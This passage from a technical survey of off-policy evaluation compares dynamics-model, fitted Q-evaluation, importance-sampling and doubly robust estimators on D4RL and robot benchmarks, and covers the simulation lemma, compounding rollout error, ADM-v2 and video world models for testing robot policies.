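| Estimator | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 |
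|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, distributional | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, standard | 27.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Standard Gaussian model | 30.1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 0.54 |

(The distributional version of fitted Q-evaluation predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average.)

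In 2021, the best dynamics model beat the alternatives on all three measures, but an ordinary one did not. The medians also hide large differences between tasks. On humanoid running, importance sampling had a rank correlation of 0.91, about the same as the autoregressive model. On ball insertion, the five policies that the autoregressive model rated highest were all poor, and its regret@5 was 0.85. Fu and colleagues noticed that the autoregressive model gave all the policies similar values where it did worse, while distributional fitted Q-evaluation, the other leading method, greatly overestimated poor policies where it did worse. Overestimating poor policies is more dangerous for someone about to deploy the top-rated one.

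Fu and colleagues did not report results for dynamics models on D4RL, and none of the other methods did well there. The doubly robust estimator had the highest median rank correlation, at 0.26. Importance sampling had the largest median absolute error of the five methods (604, against 398 for fitted Q-evaluation) but the smallest median regret@1 (0.18, against 0.24).

### Newer model-based estimators

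Later dynamics models have done much better on D4RL. Yin and colleagues pretrained TrajWorld on 80 other environments and tested it on 15 logs from Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2D. Fu and colleagues give rank correlations for twelve of these logs. TrajWorld's average rank correlation on those twelve is 0.85, compared with 0.11 for fitted Q-evaluation, 0.10 for importance sampling and 0.09 for the doubly robust estimator.

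Pretraining accounts for little of this lead, since the same network trained from scratch averaged 0.82 over all 15 logs, compared with 0.85 with pretraining. Pretraining helped most on some narrow logs. On the logs with only expert data, it raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.94 for Walker2D and from 0.49 to 0.94 for HalfCheetah. But on the log from a mediocre Hopper policy, it lowered the rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.31.

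TrajWorld is weaker at finding the single best policy. Its average regret@1 is 0.12, compared with 0.09 for an energy-based transition model from 2024. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because TrajWorld can't predict a reward above the highest one in its training data. A model trained on poor runs would then underrate the best policies in particular. A model can also rank policies well while making large errors in their values. On the log from a mediocre HalfCheetah policy, TrajWorld's rank correlation is 0.98, but its value estimates are off by 444 on average.

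*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) generates short segments of states and actions, each starting from a given state, instead of predicting one step at a time. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data through many small corrections. At each correction, the method nudges the segment toward actions that the target policy would choose and, less strongly, away from those typical of the behavior policy. Without the second nudge, the segments tend to go back to resembling the logged data. The last state of one segment becomes the first state of the next, and a separate network predicts the rewards. Segments of eight steps worked best, so a run of 768 steps needs 96 segments.

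Goli and colleagues compared the method with others on three D4RL logs and on two classic control problems, Pendulum and Acrobot, with ten target policies for each D4RL log. The rank correlations were:

| Task | Fitted Q-evaluation | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | One-step dynamics model | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Walker2D | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
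| HalfCheetah | −0.03 | 0.57 | −0.48 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Pendulum | 0.89 | −0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| **Average** | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

STITCH-OPE ranked policies most accurately on four of the five tasks, but other methods sometimes chose a better policy. On Hopper, for example, its regret@1 was 0.11, compared with 0.04 for the one-step model. In a separate test with Hopper runs of 128 to 1,000 steps, STITCH-OPE had the smallest error at every length. Importance sampling had the second-smallest error of the six methods at 128 steps but the second-largest at 1,000.

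It is unclear whether TrajWorld or STITCH-OPE is better. On the three D4RL logs that both studies used, their average rank correlations are 0.74 and 0.75, but the studies differ in discount factor and horizon. Both studies tested only simulated control tasks. Goli and colleagues warn that STITCH-OPE may generate impossible runs when the target policy takes actions that the behavior policy never took, and say that its usefulness outside robotics is an open question.

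### Correcting a model with logged outcomes

A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's estimate and uses the log to correct it. The model supplies $\hat Q(s,a)$, its predicted return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$, the average of $\hat Q$ over the target policy's choices in that state. With a dynamics model, both come from rollouts. For n logged runs, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t w_t\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

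where the states, actions and rewards are those of run $i$, and $w_t$ is the product of the importance sampling ratios up to step $t$. The expression in parentheses compares what happened at a logged step with what the model expected. If the model is right, these differences average out to zero.

Suppose there is only one decision, and doctors chose treatment B at random for 200 of 1,000 patients. The target policy gives B to everyone. The model predicts an average return of 90, but the 200 patients who received B did 20 points worse than it predicted. Each of them has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, so the correction is 200 × 5 × (−20) / 1,000 = −20, and the estimate falls to 70. When the model is reasonably good, this estimate varies less than one from importance sampling, because the weights multiply only the model's errors instead of the whole return.

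The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is correct on average if either the model or the behavior probabilities are correct. If both are somewhat wrong, part of the bias remains. For example, an analyst who thinks that doctors choose B 25% of the time will use a weight of 4 instead of 5. The correction is then −16, which leaves the estimate 4 points too high.

The correction fails when coverage is poor. If no patient received B, there are no outcomes to compare with the model's predictions for B, and the estimate stays at 90. If doctors chose B for only two patients in 1,000, each has a weight of 500, and a single patient who does 20 points worse than expected lowers the estimate by 10. Over many steps, some weights grow and others vanish, as in importance sampling. In the sepsis records, very few test patients were treated as the learned policy recommends throughout, so the late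 steps of the correction would depend on those few.

The correction can also have little effect when the estimate it starts from comes from the same log. Fu and colleagues applied it to fitted Q-evaluation, and the absolute error changed by about 1% or less on the five HalfCheetah logs, rising from 1,211 to 1,222 in one case. This is probably because fitted Q-evaluation had already been trained to make the differences used in the correction small on the logged steps. In Goli and colleagues' table, the doubly robust estimator ranks policies better than both fitted Q-evaluation and importance sampling on Hopper and worse than both on HalfCheetah.

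Blended estimators combine importance sampling on logged data with a model's predictions. MAGIC, which Philip Thomas and Emma Brunskill proposed in 2016, uses importance-weighted logged rewards for the first few steps of a run and a model for the rest. It averages the results from several switching points, with weights meant to minimize the expected squared error. Suppose an unbiased importance sampling estimate has a standard error of 10, and an independent model estimate has a bias of 5 and a standard error of 1. The best mixture gives the model about 79% of the weight and has a root-mean-square error of 4.5, compared with 5.1 for the model alone. But finding that mixture requires knowing the model's bias, and the log provides only the difference between the two estimates, where noise of size 10 can easily hide a bias of 5.

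### Choosing an estimator without the true values

Outside a simulator, an analyst has no true values to check estimators against. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. People use off-policy evaluation to choose a training algorithm's settings, but evaluation methods such as dynamics models and fitted Q-evaluation have settings that must also be chosen.

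When outcomes are random, measuring how far a dynamics model's sampled next states are from the recorded ones can favor the wrong model. Suppose a patient's blood pressure will be 60 or 100 with equal probability. A correct model also samples 60 or 100, so it misses by 40 half the time, and its mean squared error is 800. A model that always predicts 80 has a mean squared error of only 400, though it never predicts the dangerous drop. Scoring models by likelihood avoids this problem, but many simulators produce samples without giving their probabilities.

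Learned value functions have a similar problem. A correct $Q(s,a)$ equals the average of $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the target policy's action in the next state, but each logged record shows only one of the possible next states. Suppose patients move from a first state to either a good state, which ends with a reward of 100, or a bad one, which ends with 0, with equal probability and no discounting. The correct values are 50 for the first state, 100 for the good one and 0 for the bad one. Another function assigns them 60, 85 and 35. The average squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ across the records is 1,250 for the correct function and 675 for the other, so choosing the function with the smaller error selects the one that overrates the policy by 10 points.

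Liu and colleagues' method, LSTD-Tournament, averages the gaps without squaring them, so that random differences cancel. To keep real errors from canceling as well, it first multiplies the gaps by the values that each candidate function $Q_k$ assigns, and then takes the worst result:

$$\text{score}(Q_i)=\max_k\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',a')\big)\big]\Big|$$

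The candidate value function with the lowest score is selected. In the example, the correct function scores 0 and the other scores 375. A dynamics model can be scored the same way, because rollouts in it produce a value function.

If one of the candidates is correct and the log has enough coverage, four times as much held-out data halves the bound on the error of the chosen estimate. The earlier method that Liu and colleagues build on needs sixteen times as much data for the same improvement. They tested the selectors on Hopper with candidates derived from altered versions of the true simulator, so they could control how wrong each candidate was. LSTD-Tournament did better than the earlier methods.

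The guarantee weakens when two candidates are nearly the same, which often happens when they differ only in a setting such as the learning rate. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) multiply the gaps by the differences between candidates instead, and subtract a penalty based on the size of those differences. Their guarantees hold even when candidates are nearly the same or none is exactly right. The basic version of their method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and about equally accurate on DOPE.

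Neither tournament can make up for missing coverage. Suppose the target policy withholds treatment in a state where every logged patient received it. One candidate assigns that choice a value of 100 and another assigns it −100, and each candidate's values for earlier states are consistent with the value it assigns. No held-out record begins with that state and action, so both candidates can satisfy the equation on every record and score zero. The analyst needs outside knowledge or new trials to decide between them.

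## How prediction errors grow over long rollouts

A dynamics model that predicts one step well can still be far off after a hundred, because in a rollout each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose a model overstates a patient's blood pressure by one point per step. After ten steps, the simulated patient's pressure is ten points higher than a real patient's would be, even though the model's one-step error has stayed the same.

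Drift also leads to new errors. The simulated patient may now combine near-normal blood pressure with the laboratory results of someone in shock. No logged patient had this combination, so the model has to extrapolate. The policy may also withdraw the vasopressor because the pressure looks healthy, which takes the rollout further from the log. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that local errors alter later predictions most when a rollout leaves the region that the training data cover.

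*SkyJEPA* (2026) measures how much of a model's error comes from feeding its predictions back in as inputs. It divides a drone model's error when running on its own predictions by its error when given the true state at every step. A ratio above 1 indicates that errors compound. Over long horizons, the ratio was lower for a model that predicts in a learned, compressed representation than for one that predicts the drone's state directly.

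How fast the drift grows depends on whether the system amplifies small differences. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and a difference between two states grows by at most a factor of L per step. As Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, write it, the error after k steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1})$$

For ε = 0.01, this gives:

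| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of analysis to Kavosh Asadi and colleagues, who published it in 2018. L depends on the policy as well as on the physics. A policy that returns a robot to the same posture after every disturbance shrinks differences, which keeps L below 1. Contact with the ground enlarges them. If a foot lands in the real run but just misses in the simulated one, a tiny difference becomes a large one in a single step. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore considers long rollouts inherently brittle in tasks with a lot of contact, and says the known remedies help but don't remove the problem.

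### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, derives a limit on the error in a policy's value from a limit on the model's one-step errors. It measures one-step error by total variation distance, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a patient has an 80% chance of improving and a 20% chance of getting worse, and the model predicts 79% and 21%, the distance is 0.01.

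Suppose this distance is at most δ in every state, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model predicts them correctly. Every value then lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Let D be the largest gap, over all states, between the true value and the value in the model. The proof has three steps:

1. The immediate reward is the same in the world and in the model, so the gap comes only from the next state onward, which γ discounts.
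2. The model sends at most δ of the probability to wrong next states. At worst, it moves this share between a state with the highest possible value and one worth nothing, which changes the result by δ/(1−γ).
3. The model can also assign the wrong value to the next state, by at most D.

Together these give D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

$$D\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An error of up to $\varepsilon_R$ in the predicted reward adds at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the value error. Transition errors are more serious because their effect grows with the square of the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99 and the maximum value is 100, so an estimate of 60 would be compatible with any possible true value.

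*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the classical bound overcounts error. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the bound's recursion adds these errors together, giving an impossible total of 150% after 150 steps.

One way to measure how closely a simulated rollout matches the real one is to track the overlap between their state distributions. The overlap at step t is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the true and simulated probabilities. It starts at 1 because both runs begin in the same state. If the model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the next-step probability from any state, each step preserves at least 1−δ of the overlap, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1−δ)^t. With δ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200.

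The overlapping part earns the same reward in the world and in the model. At worst, the rest earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$D\le\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\delta)^t\big)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The classical bound is the same sum with tδ in place of 1−(1−δ)^t. The two nearly agree as long as the model has misplaced little of the probability within the effective horizon. For δ = 0.01:

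| γ | Maximum value | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound is possible under these assumptions. The true system has two states that it can never leave. The first gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives 0. The model is wrong only about the first state, where it predicts a 1% chance per step of moving to the second. With γ = 0.99, the first state has a value of 100 in the true system and 50.25 in the model.

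The reverse error is more dangerous. If patients have a 1% chance per step of an irreversible decline that the model leaves out, the model's estimate of their state's value is 100, when the true value is 50.25. Such a small risk is hard to find in a log because it would show up only about three times in 300 recorded steps.

Lobel and Parr also adapt the bound to undiscounted runs of H steps, where it becomes H − (1−(1−δ)^H)/δ. For 1,000 steps, a common length in robot simulations, an error of 1% per step gives a bound of 900 out of a possible 1,000. Reducing the bound to 100 would require a one-step error of about 0.02%.

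### Why real errors can be much smaller

The worst case occurs only when every error has a permanent effect and pushes the value in the same direction. Suppose patients in the bad state of the two-state example have a 50% chance of recovering at each step, both in the world and in the model. The model makes the same 1% error in the good state, but the gap in value falls from 49.75 to about 1.9. Errors also partly cancel when some raise the value and others lower it.

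Total variation also doesn't measure how far off a prediction is. A deterministic model that always misplaces a robot's foot by a millimeter has a distance of 1, the maximum, because it never predicts the exact next state. The lemma then allows almost any error in value. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Enhanced Model-Based Policy Optimization*, use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move to make the two distributions match by how far it has to move. If the model's value changes by at most K points per centimeter, a one-step Wasserstein error of w centimeters changes the expected value of the next state by at most Kw points. Substituting this into Voloshin and colleagues' formula for the error of a value estimate gives a bound of γKw/(1−γ). With K = 2, w = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is about 2 points. The bound becomes useless when K is very large,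 as in states where a difference of a centimeter determines whether the robot falls.

Both kinds of bound assume that the one-step error stays below a limit even in states that the log hardly covers, so held-out data cannot confirm this assumption.

### Shorter rollouts with a learned value at the end

One way to limit compounding is to stop after n steps and let a learned value function estimate the rest:

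$$\hat V(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t+\gamma^n\,V_{\text{learned}}(\hat s_n)$$

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting tradeoff. Longer rollouts accumulate more model error, but shorter ones depend more on the learned value, whose errors can spread through bootstrapping. With γ = 0.99 and steady rewards, the rewards in a ten-step rollout make up about 10% of the estimated return, and the learned value makes up the rest. If the learned value is 10 points too high, the estimate is 9 points too high. With a 100-step rollout, the same error adds only 3.7 points, but model error has had ten times as many steps to accumulate.

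For policy evaluation, a very short rollout therefore brings back most of the weaknesses of fitted Q-evaluation. It also can't show whether a policy avoids harm that happens after the rollout ends. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a rollout's short-term accuracy does not establish that a long-term safety condition holds.

### Predicting several steps at once

Another approach is to make fewer predictions. Park and colleagues use a model that takes a state and a block of actions (an action chunk) and predicts the state at the end of the block. With ten actions per chunk, a 100-step rollout feeds a prediction back into the model nine times instead of 99. They tested chunks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions on 100-step runs of a simulated robot puzzle. The one-step model's error kept growing, and longer chunks reduced error substantially.

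But longer chunks are harder to learn, and policies trained with very long ones did worse. Park and colleagues' method, MAC, uses chunks of ten. It solved 99% of the trials on a long version of the puzzle and 30% on a task with eight cubes, where earlier model-based methods scored 1% or less. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to walk through a giant maze, MAC scored zero, like all the other model-based methods, while the best model-free method reached 82%. Park and colleagues blame the abrupt changes in motion when feet hit the ground.

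A model that predicts in chunks needs all the actions in a chunk before it predicts anything, so it can't evaluate a policy that reacts to every new state. Song and colleagues' model predicts every state within the chunk, but their policy still chooses the whole chunk of actions in advance when it trains in the model. In use, the policy carries out only the first action and then chooses again. The model therefore predicts the return of a slightly different policy from the one that runs.

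Diffusion models can also generate a whole sequence at once, as STITCH-OPE does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such a model with one-step models for training policies. The one-step models had severe compounding error even though the comparison limited their rollouts to five steps.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

The right rollout length may differ from state to state. Wang and colleagues train one model that predicts forward in time and another that predicts backward, and generate data in whichever direction the estimated error grows more slowly. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), rollouts for policy training end when uncertainty passes a threshold.

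Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply the idea while training the dynamics model itself. Some models train on their own multi-step forecasts so that they learn to handle their own errors, but early in training long forecasts are mostly noise. Zymla and colleagues cut off each forecast when their network's five prediction heads disagree too much, so the forecasts get longer as the model improves.

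They tested this on simulated data from ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. A model trained on eight-step forecasts had the smallest error at 32 steps (0.274) but the largest at 160 (0.458). The adaptive model's errors were 0.288 and 0.389. A model that always trained on 32-step forecasts had larger errors than the adaptive one at both lengths (0.314 and 0.429) and needed 3.5 times as many forecast steps.

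Stopping rollouts early is harder in evaluation, because the estimate must include the rewards after the stop. The analyst has to fill these in with a learned value or a fixed guess. If one policy's rollouts stop after 50 steps and another's after 500, the ranking of the two policies may depend mostly on the filled-in values.

### Evaluating policies with ADM-v2

In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to make full-length rollouts accurate enough to use without cutting them short. Their model, the second version of the Any-step Dynamics Model, converts a state into a hidden vector and updates that vector with each action. A decoder predicts the state and reward after every update, but the model feeds a predicted state back in only once every m steps, when it converts the latest one into a new hidden vector. With m = 5, a 1,000-step rollout feeds a predicted state back about 200 times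 instead of about 1,000.

ADM-v2 predicts a state at every step, so unlike an action-chunk model, it can evaluate a policy that reacts at every step. The policy chooses its actions from these predicted states, so errors can still spread through the policy's actions.

ADM-v2 estimates uncertainty by running m staggered copies of the rollout that start from successive logged states. At each step, the copies predict the same next state from different distances back. The model continues the rollout with one of these predictions, chosen at random, and uses their variance as the uncertainty score. On data from a mediocre Hopper policy, this score had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's actual error over full-length rollouts, compared with 0.58 for an ensemble of one-step models. Over ten steps, the correlations were 0.98 for ADM-v2 and 0.93 for the ensemble.

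Lin and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's true value and its value in the model by

$$\frac{2\gamma\,r_{\max}\,\delta_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}+\frac{2\gamma\,r_{\max}\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4\,r_{\max}\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total variation error of any direct prediction from one to m steps ahead, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance between the target and behavior policies' action distributions in any state. For m = 1, the bound is a standard one for one-step models. With γ = 0.99 and m = 5, the first term is smaller than it is for a one-step model if the largest direct error is less than about 4.9 times the one-step error. Lin and colleagues found a value of m that met this condition on almost all of 12 logs, but they checked it with average prediction errors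 instead of total variation distances.

The other two terms do not depend on m, and they make the bound too loose to guarantee much about a new policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, they add up to 202, about twice the maximum value, even when the target policy differs from the behavior policy by only 0.01. The evidence for ADM-v2 therefore comes from its test results.

In the first test, Lin and colleagues took 100 held-out runs from each of the 12 logs and replayed the recorded actions in ADM-v2 and four other models for up to 1,000 steps. The other models were the original any-step model, an ensemble of one-step models, a recurrent network that takes in its own predicted states, and a version of Dreamer adapted from images to lists of numbers. ADM-v2 had the lowest error curve in most cases, and on the Hopper log, which they discuss in detail, its error had not grown out of control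 by the end. Because the actions were recorded in advance, the curves do not show how errors grow when a new policy responds to the predictions.

The second test used DOPE's target policies, with five logs each for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. These are the averages over the 15 logs:

| Estimator | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 552 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
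| Doubly robust | 568 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Importance sampling | 712 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Dreamer, adapted | 626 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble of one-step models | 549 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Recurrent network | 508 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Original any-step model | 452 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| ADM-v2 | 401 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

The recurrent network is the most informative comparison because it is similar to ADM-v2 but feeds its predicted states back at every step. Much of ADM-v2's improvement seems to come from avoiding most of that feedback. Lin and colleagues did not compare ADM-v2 with TrajWorld, whose published averages for rank correlation and regret@1 are slightly better.

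ADM-v2's averages include some poor results. On data logged from an expert Walker2D policy, its rank correlation was only 0.15. Its regret@1 was 0.44, compared with 0.06 for fitted Q-evaluation. On HalfCheetah, it ranked policies well, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.94, but misestimated their returns by 711 to 915 on average.

All of this evidence about long-range prediction and policy evaluation comes from three simulated locomotion robots, whose physics is deterministic and whose logs record the full state. Hospital records capture only part of a patient's state, and patients do not respond deterministically. Lin and colleagues also did not test ADM-v2 on data from real robots.

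### Training policies in full-length rollouts

Lin and colleagues also trained policies in the models, subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty score from the reward. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO, an earlier method that trains on short rollouts in an ensemble, averaged 70.3 over 12 D4RL logs, but 36.5 with full-length rollouts. The original any-step model fell from 81.0 to 56.4 with the same change. ADM-v2 scored 87.6 with full-length rollouts, compared with 83.7 for the best method that used short ones.

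Longer rollouts lowered MOPO's score on some tasks and raised it on others. On data from mediocre policies, its score fell from 73.0 to −1.0 for HalfCheetah and from 84.1 to 27.0 for Walker2D, but rose from 62.8 to 104.2 for Hopper. Its average on the nine logs in the NeoRL benchmark rose slightly, from 28.5 to 32.4, though the 28.5 comes from an earlier publication. ADM-v2 averaged 79.0 on the same logs.

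The size of the uncertainty penalty matters about as much as the model. On the mediocre Hopper log, with 1,000-step rollouts, ADM-v2 scored 69.4 with the smallest penalty and 107.5 with the largest, while the ensemble scored 44.0 and 103.8. A large enough penalty therefore nearly closed the gap between the two models. Lin and colleagues set the penalty (from 0.05 to 100) and m (from 2 to 6) separately for each log. An analyst who has only a log would have to choose both without seeing the true scores.

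ADM-v2 often needed little data. It still scored 102.6 with 5% of the mediocre Hopper log, but its score dropped from 107.0 to 12.7 with 5% of another Hopper log, recorded while a policy was learning.

Outside locomotion, Lin and colleagues tested only policy training, on five simulated manipulation tasks. ADM-v2 scored between 13 and 77 and beat the other model-based methods they tested on all five. They did not include MAC. Park and colleagues report higher scores for MAC in four of the same five environments, averaged over several tasks in each.

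The trained locomotion policies were sensitive to changes in the simulator. When Lin and colleagues made gravity 10% weaker or stronger, the score of the policy trained on the mediocre Hopper log fell from 107.6 to about 60.

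## Video world models as tests of robot policies

A robot that works from camera images needs a dynamics model that predicts images. In 2025 and 2026, robotics groups began using these video world models to test policies for handling objects. Testing on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of a policy called OpenVLA. People also can't reset the objects to exactly the same positions each time. A conventional physics simulator can, but someone has to build a digital copy of every scene, and simulators often get cloth and contact wrong.

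Most of the policies under test are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. A test has five steps:

1. The video model starts from real camera images of the scene.
2. The policy takes in those images and outputs a short block of actions.
3. The video model generates the images that the cameras would record during those actions.
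4. The policy takes in the latest generated images and chooses the next block, and so on until the run ends.
5. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the robot completed the task.

The share of successful videos estimates the policy's success rate, which equals its value if success earns a reward of 1 at the end and there is no discounting.

Two early systems, WorldEval and WorldGym, showed that success rates in generated video can track success rates on real robots. WorldGym used a vision-language model to judge success and generated only one camera view. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider the single view a weakness because the gripper often hides the object from one camera. Their model, WEAVER, generates two views. Ma and colleagues say the early work mostly showed that testing policies in generated video is possible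 and left open which designs are reliable.

Compounding error is easy to see in generated video. Ctrl-World, which several of these studies use for comparison, generates five frames at a time from six recent ones. It learned from real frames, but in a long rollout it has to continue from frames it generated, so its errors build up. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, show a bowl dissolving into a blob within seconds. They then trained the model on its own long rollouts, rewarding the continuations closest to the real video, and human raters preferred the new videos 80% of the time.

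### Live policies and replayed actions

Some studies give the video model actions recorded in a past run, instead of having the policy react to generated images, and compare the generated outcome with the known one. Jain and colleagues use this method, as do *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *Physical Canvas* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the policy acts on generated images. The model in *Physical Canvas* also predicts touch sensor readings.

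| Study | Policies | Trials | True outcomes from | Actions | Correlation with true success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | 8 | 300 per policy | Simulator | Live | 0.99 |
| Xing and colleagues | 3 types | 9 batches on each of 4 tasks | Real robot | Live | 0.89 (mean of 4 tasks) |
| Jain and colleagues | 2 | 20 per task, 5 tasks | Real robot | Replayed | 0.86 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 60 per policy | Simulator | Replayed | 0.96 |
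| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 90 per policy | Real robot | Replayed | 0.98 |

These are the results for each study's best model. The correlations are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line.

Replay tests the video model but not the whole procedure, because the policy has to be run on a real robot first to record the actions. Replay can also make prediction easier. If the gripper misses a cup in the real run, the policy may go back for a second try, and that movement reveals the miss. A live policy that sees a generated image of a successful grasp would carry on. In other cases, replay is harder. If the generated cup is a centimeter out of place, the recorded actions miss it, while a live policy could adjust. Good results with replay therefore don't establish how well the same model would work with a live policy.

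### What WMBench measured

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, WMBench, to find out what makes a video model a good test of robot policies. It contains 2,989 paired trajectories on eight tasks, such as putting a banana into a basket and folding paper boxes. A person steered the robot in about half of them, and a policy called GigaBrain controlled it in the rest, sometimes unsuccessfully. Ma and colleagues removed policy runs with ambiguous outcomes, so the benchmark is probably somewhat easier than real use.

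They compared seven video models and also drew on a public competition with more than 100 teams. From the competition entries they sampled 324,000 generated segments, which they chained into complete runs of 20 to 30 segments. That makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 runs. Three people scored each one:

| Score | Outcome | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same as in the real run | Accurate motion and realistic physics |
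| 2 | Same as in the real run | Distorted objects, unrealistic contact or a slightly misaligned arm |
| 1 | Different | Stable, and the arm generally follows the actions |
| 0 | Different | Severely distorted or nonsensical |

Ma and colleagues conclude that faithfulness to the robot's actions over long rollouts matters more than short-term visual realism. In one experiment behind this conclusion, they compared generated video with real video over 40 seconds and scored its pixel accuracy, where higher is better. Five existing models scored between 13.4 and 14.5 in the first eight seconds and between 6.9 and 13.4 in the last eight. The model that fell furthest had started in the middle of the group. Giving one model a memory of the first frame and selected later ones raised its score from 14.5 to 19.8 in the first eight seconds and from 13.4 to 17.4 in the last eight.

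In another experiment, Ma and colleagues varied how the model receives the robot's actions and measured how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path, on a scale where 1 is best. A model that received no actions scored 0.158. Supplying the actions as a separate input, available to the network during generation, raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the planned motion as images aligned with the video frames raised it to 0.353.

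Both experiments measure the quality of the video, not whether it shows the right outcome. The comparison with human scores supports the conclusion less clearly. Among the competition entries, visual fidelity had a correlation of 0.78 with the human score, higher than any other group of measures, compared with 0.71 for geometry. Part of the correlation with visual fidelity comes from the scale itself, because a clean video scores 3 and a distorted one with the same outcome scores 2.

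Measures of visual stability were misleading because they correlated negatively with the human score (−0.45 for a steady background and −0.42 for steady pixel colors). A model that ignores the actions and generates a frozen picture scores well on both. The human scores are therefore a good reason not to reward stillness, but they don't show that realism is unimportant.

The same caution applies to GigaWorld-1, which Ma and colleagues built from these findings and trained on nearly 13,000 hours of video. They report a 14.9% improvement over the best general-purpose model, but that figure is for the average of six video measures (0.683, up from 0.595), not for correctly predicted outcomes. One of the six, which compares written descriptions of the generated and real videos, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human score.

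Ma and colleagues also recommend adding general videos of physical events to the training data, because this raised an average of seven measures from 0.565 to 0.614. The gain came from a measure of how steady pixel colors are, which their own analysis had found misleading. The average of the other six fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

### Invented and missed successes

A video model can show a policy succeeding when the actual run failed, or failing when the actual run succeeded. Li and colleagues counted both kinds of error. They ran four policies in a simulator on three two-arm tasks (hitting a block with a hammer, handing over a block and placing a pair of shoes), which gave 96 successes and 144 failures. They then replayed the actions in two video models and had people judge the videos without knowing which model had made them.

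| Video model | Invented successes (of 144 failures) | Missed successes (of 96) | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 | 13 | +5.4 points |
| DreamTrue | 12 | 11 | +0.4 points |

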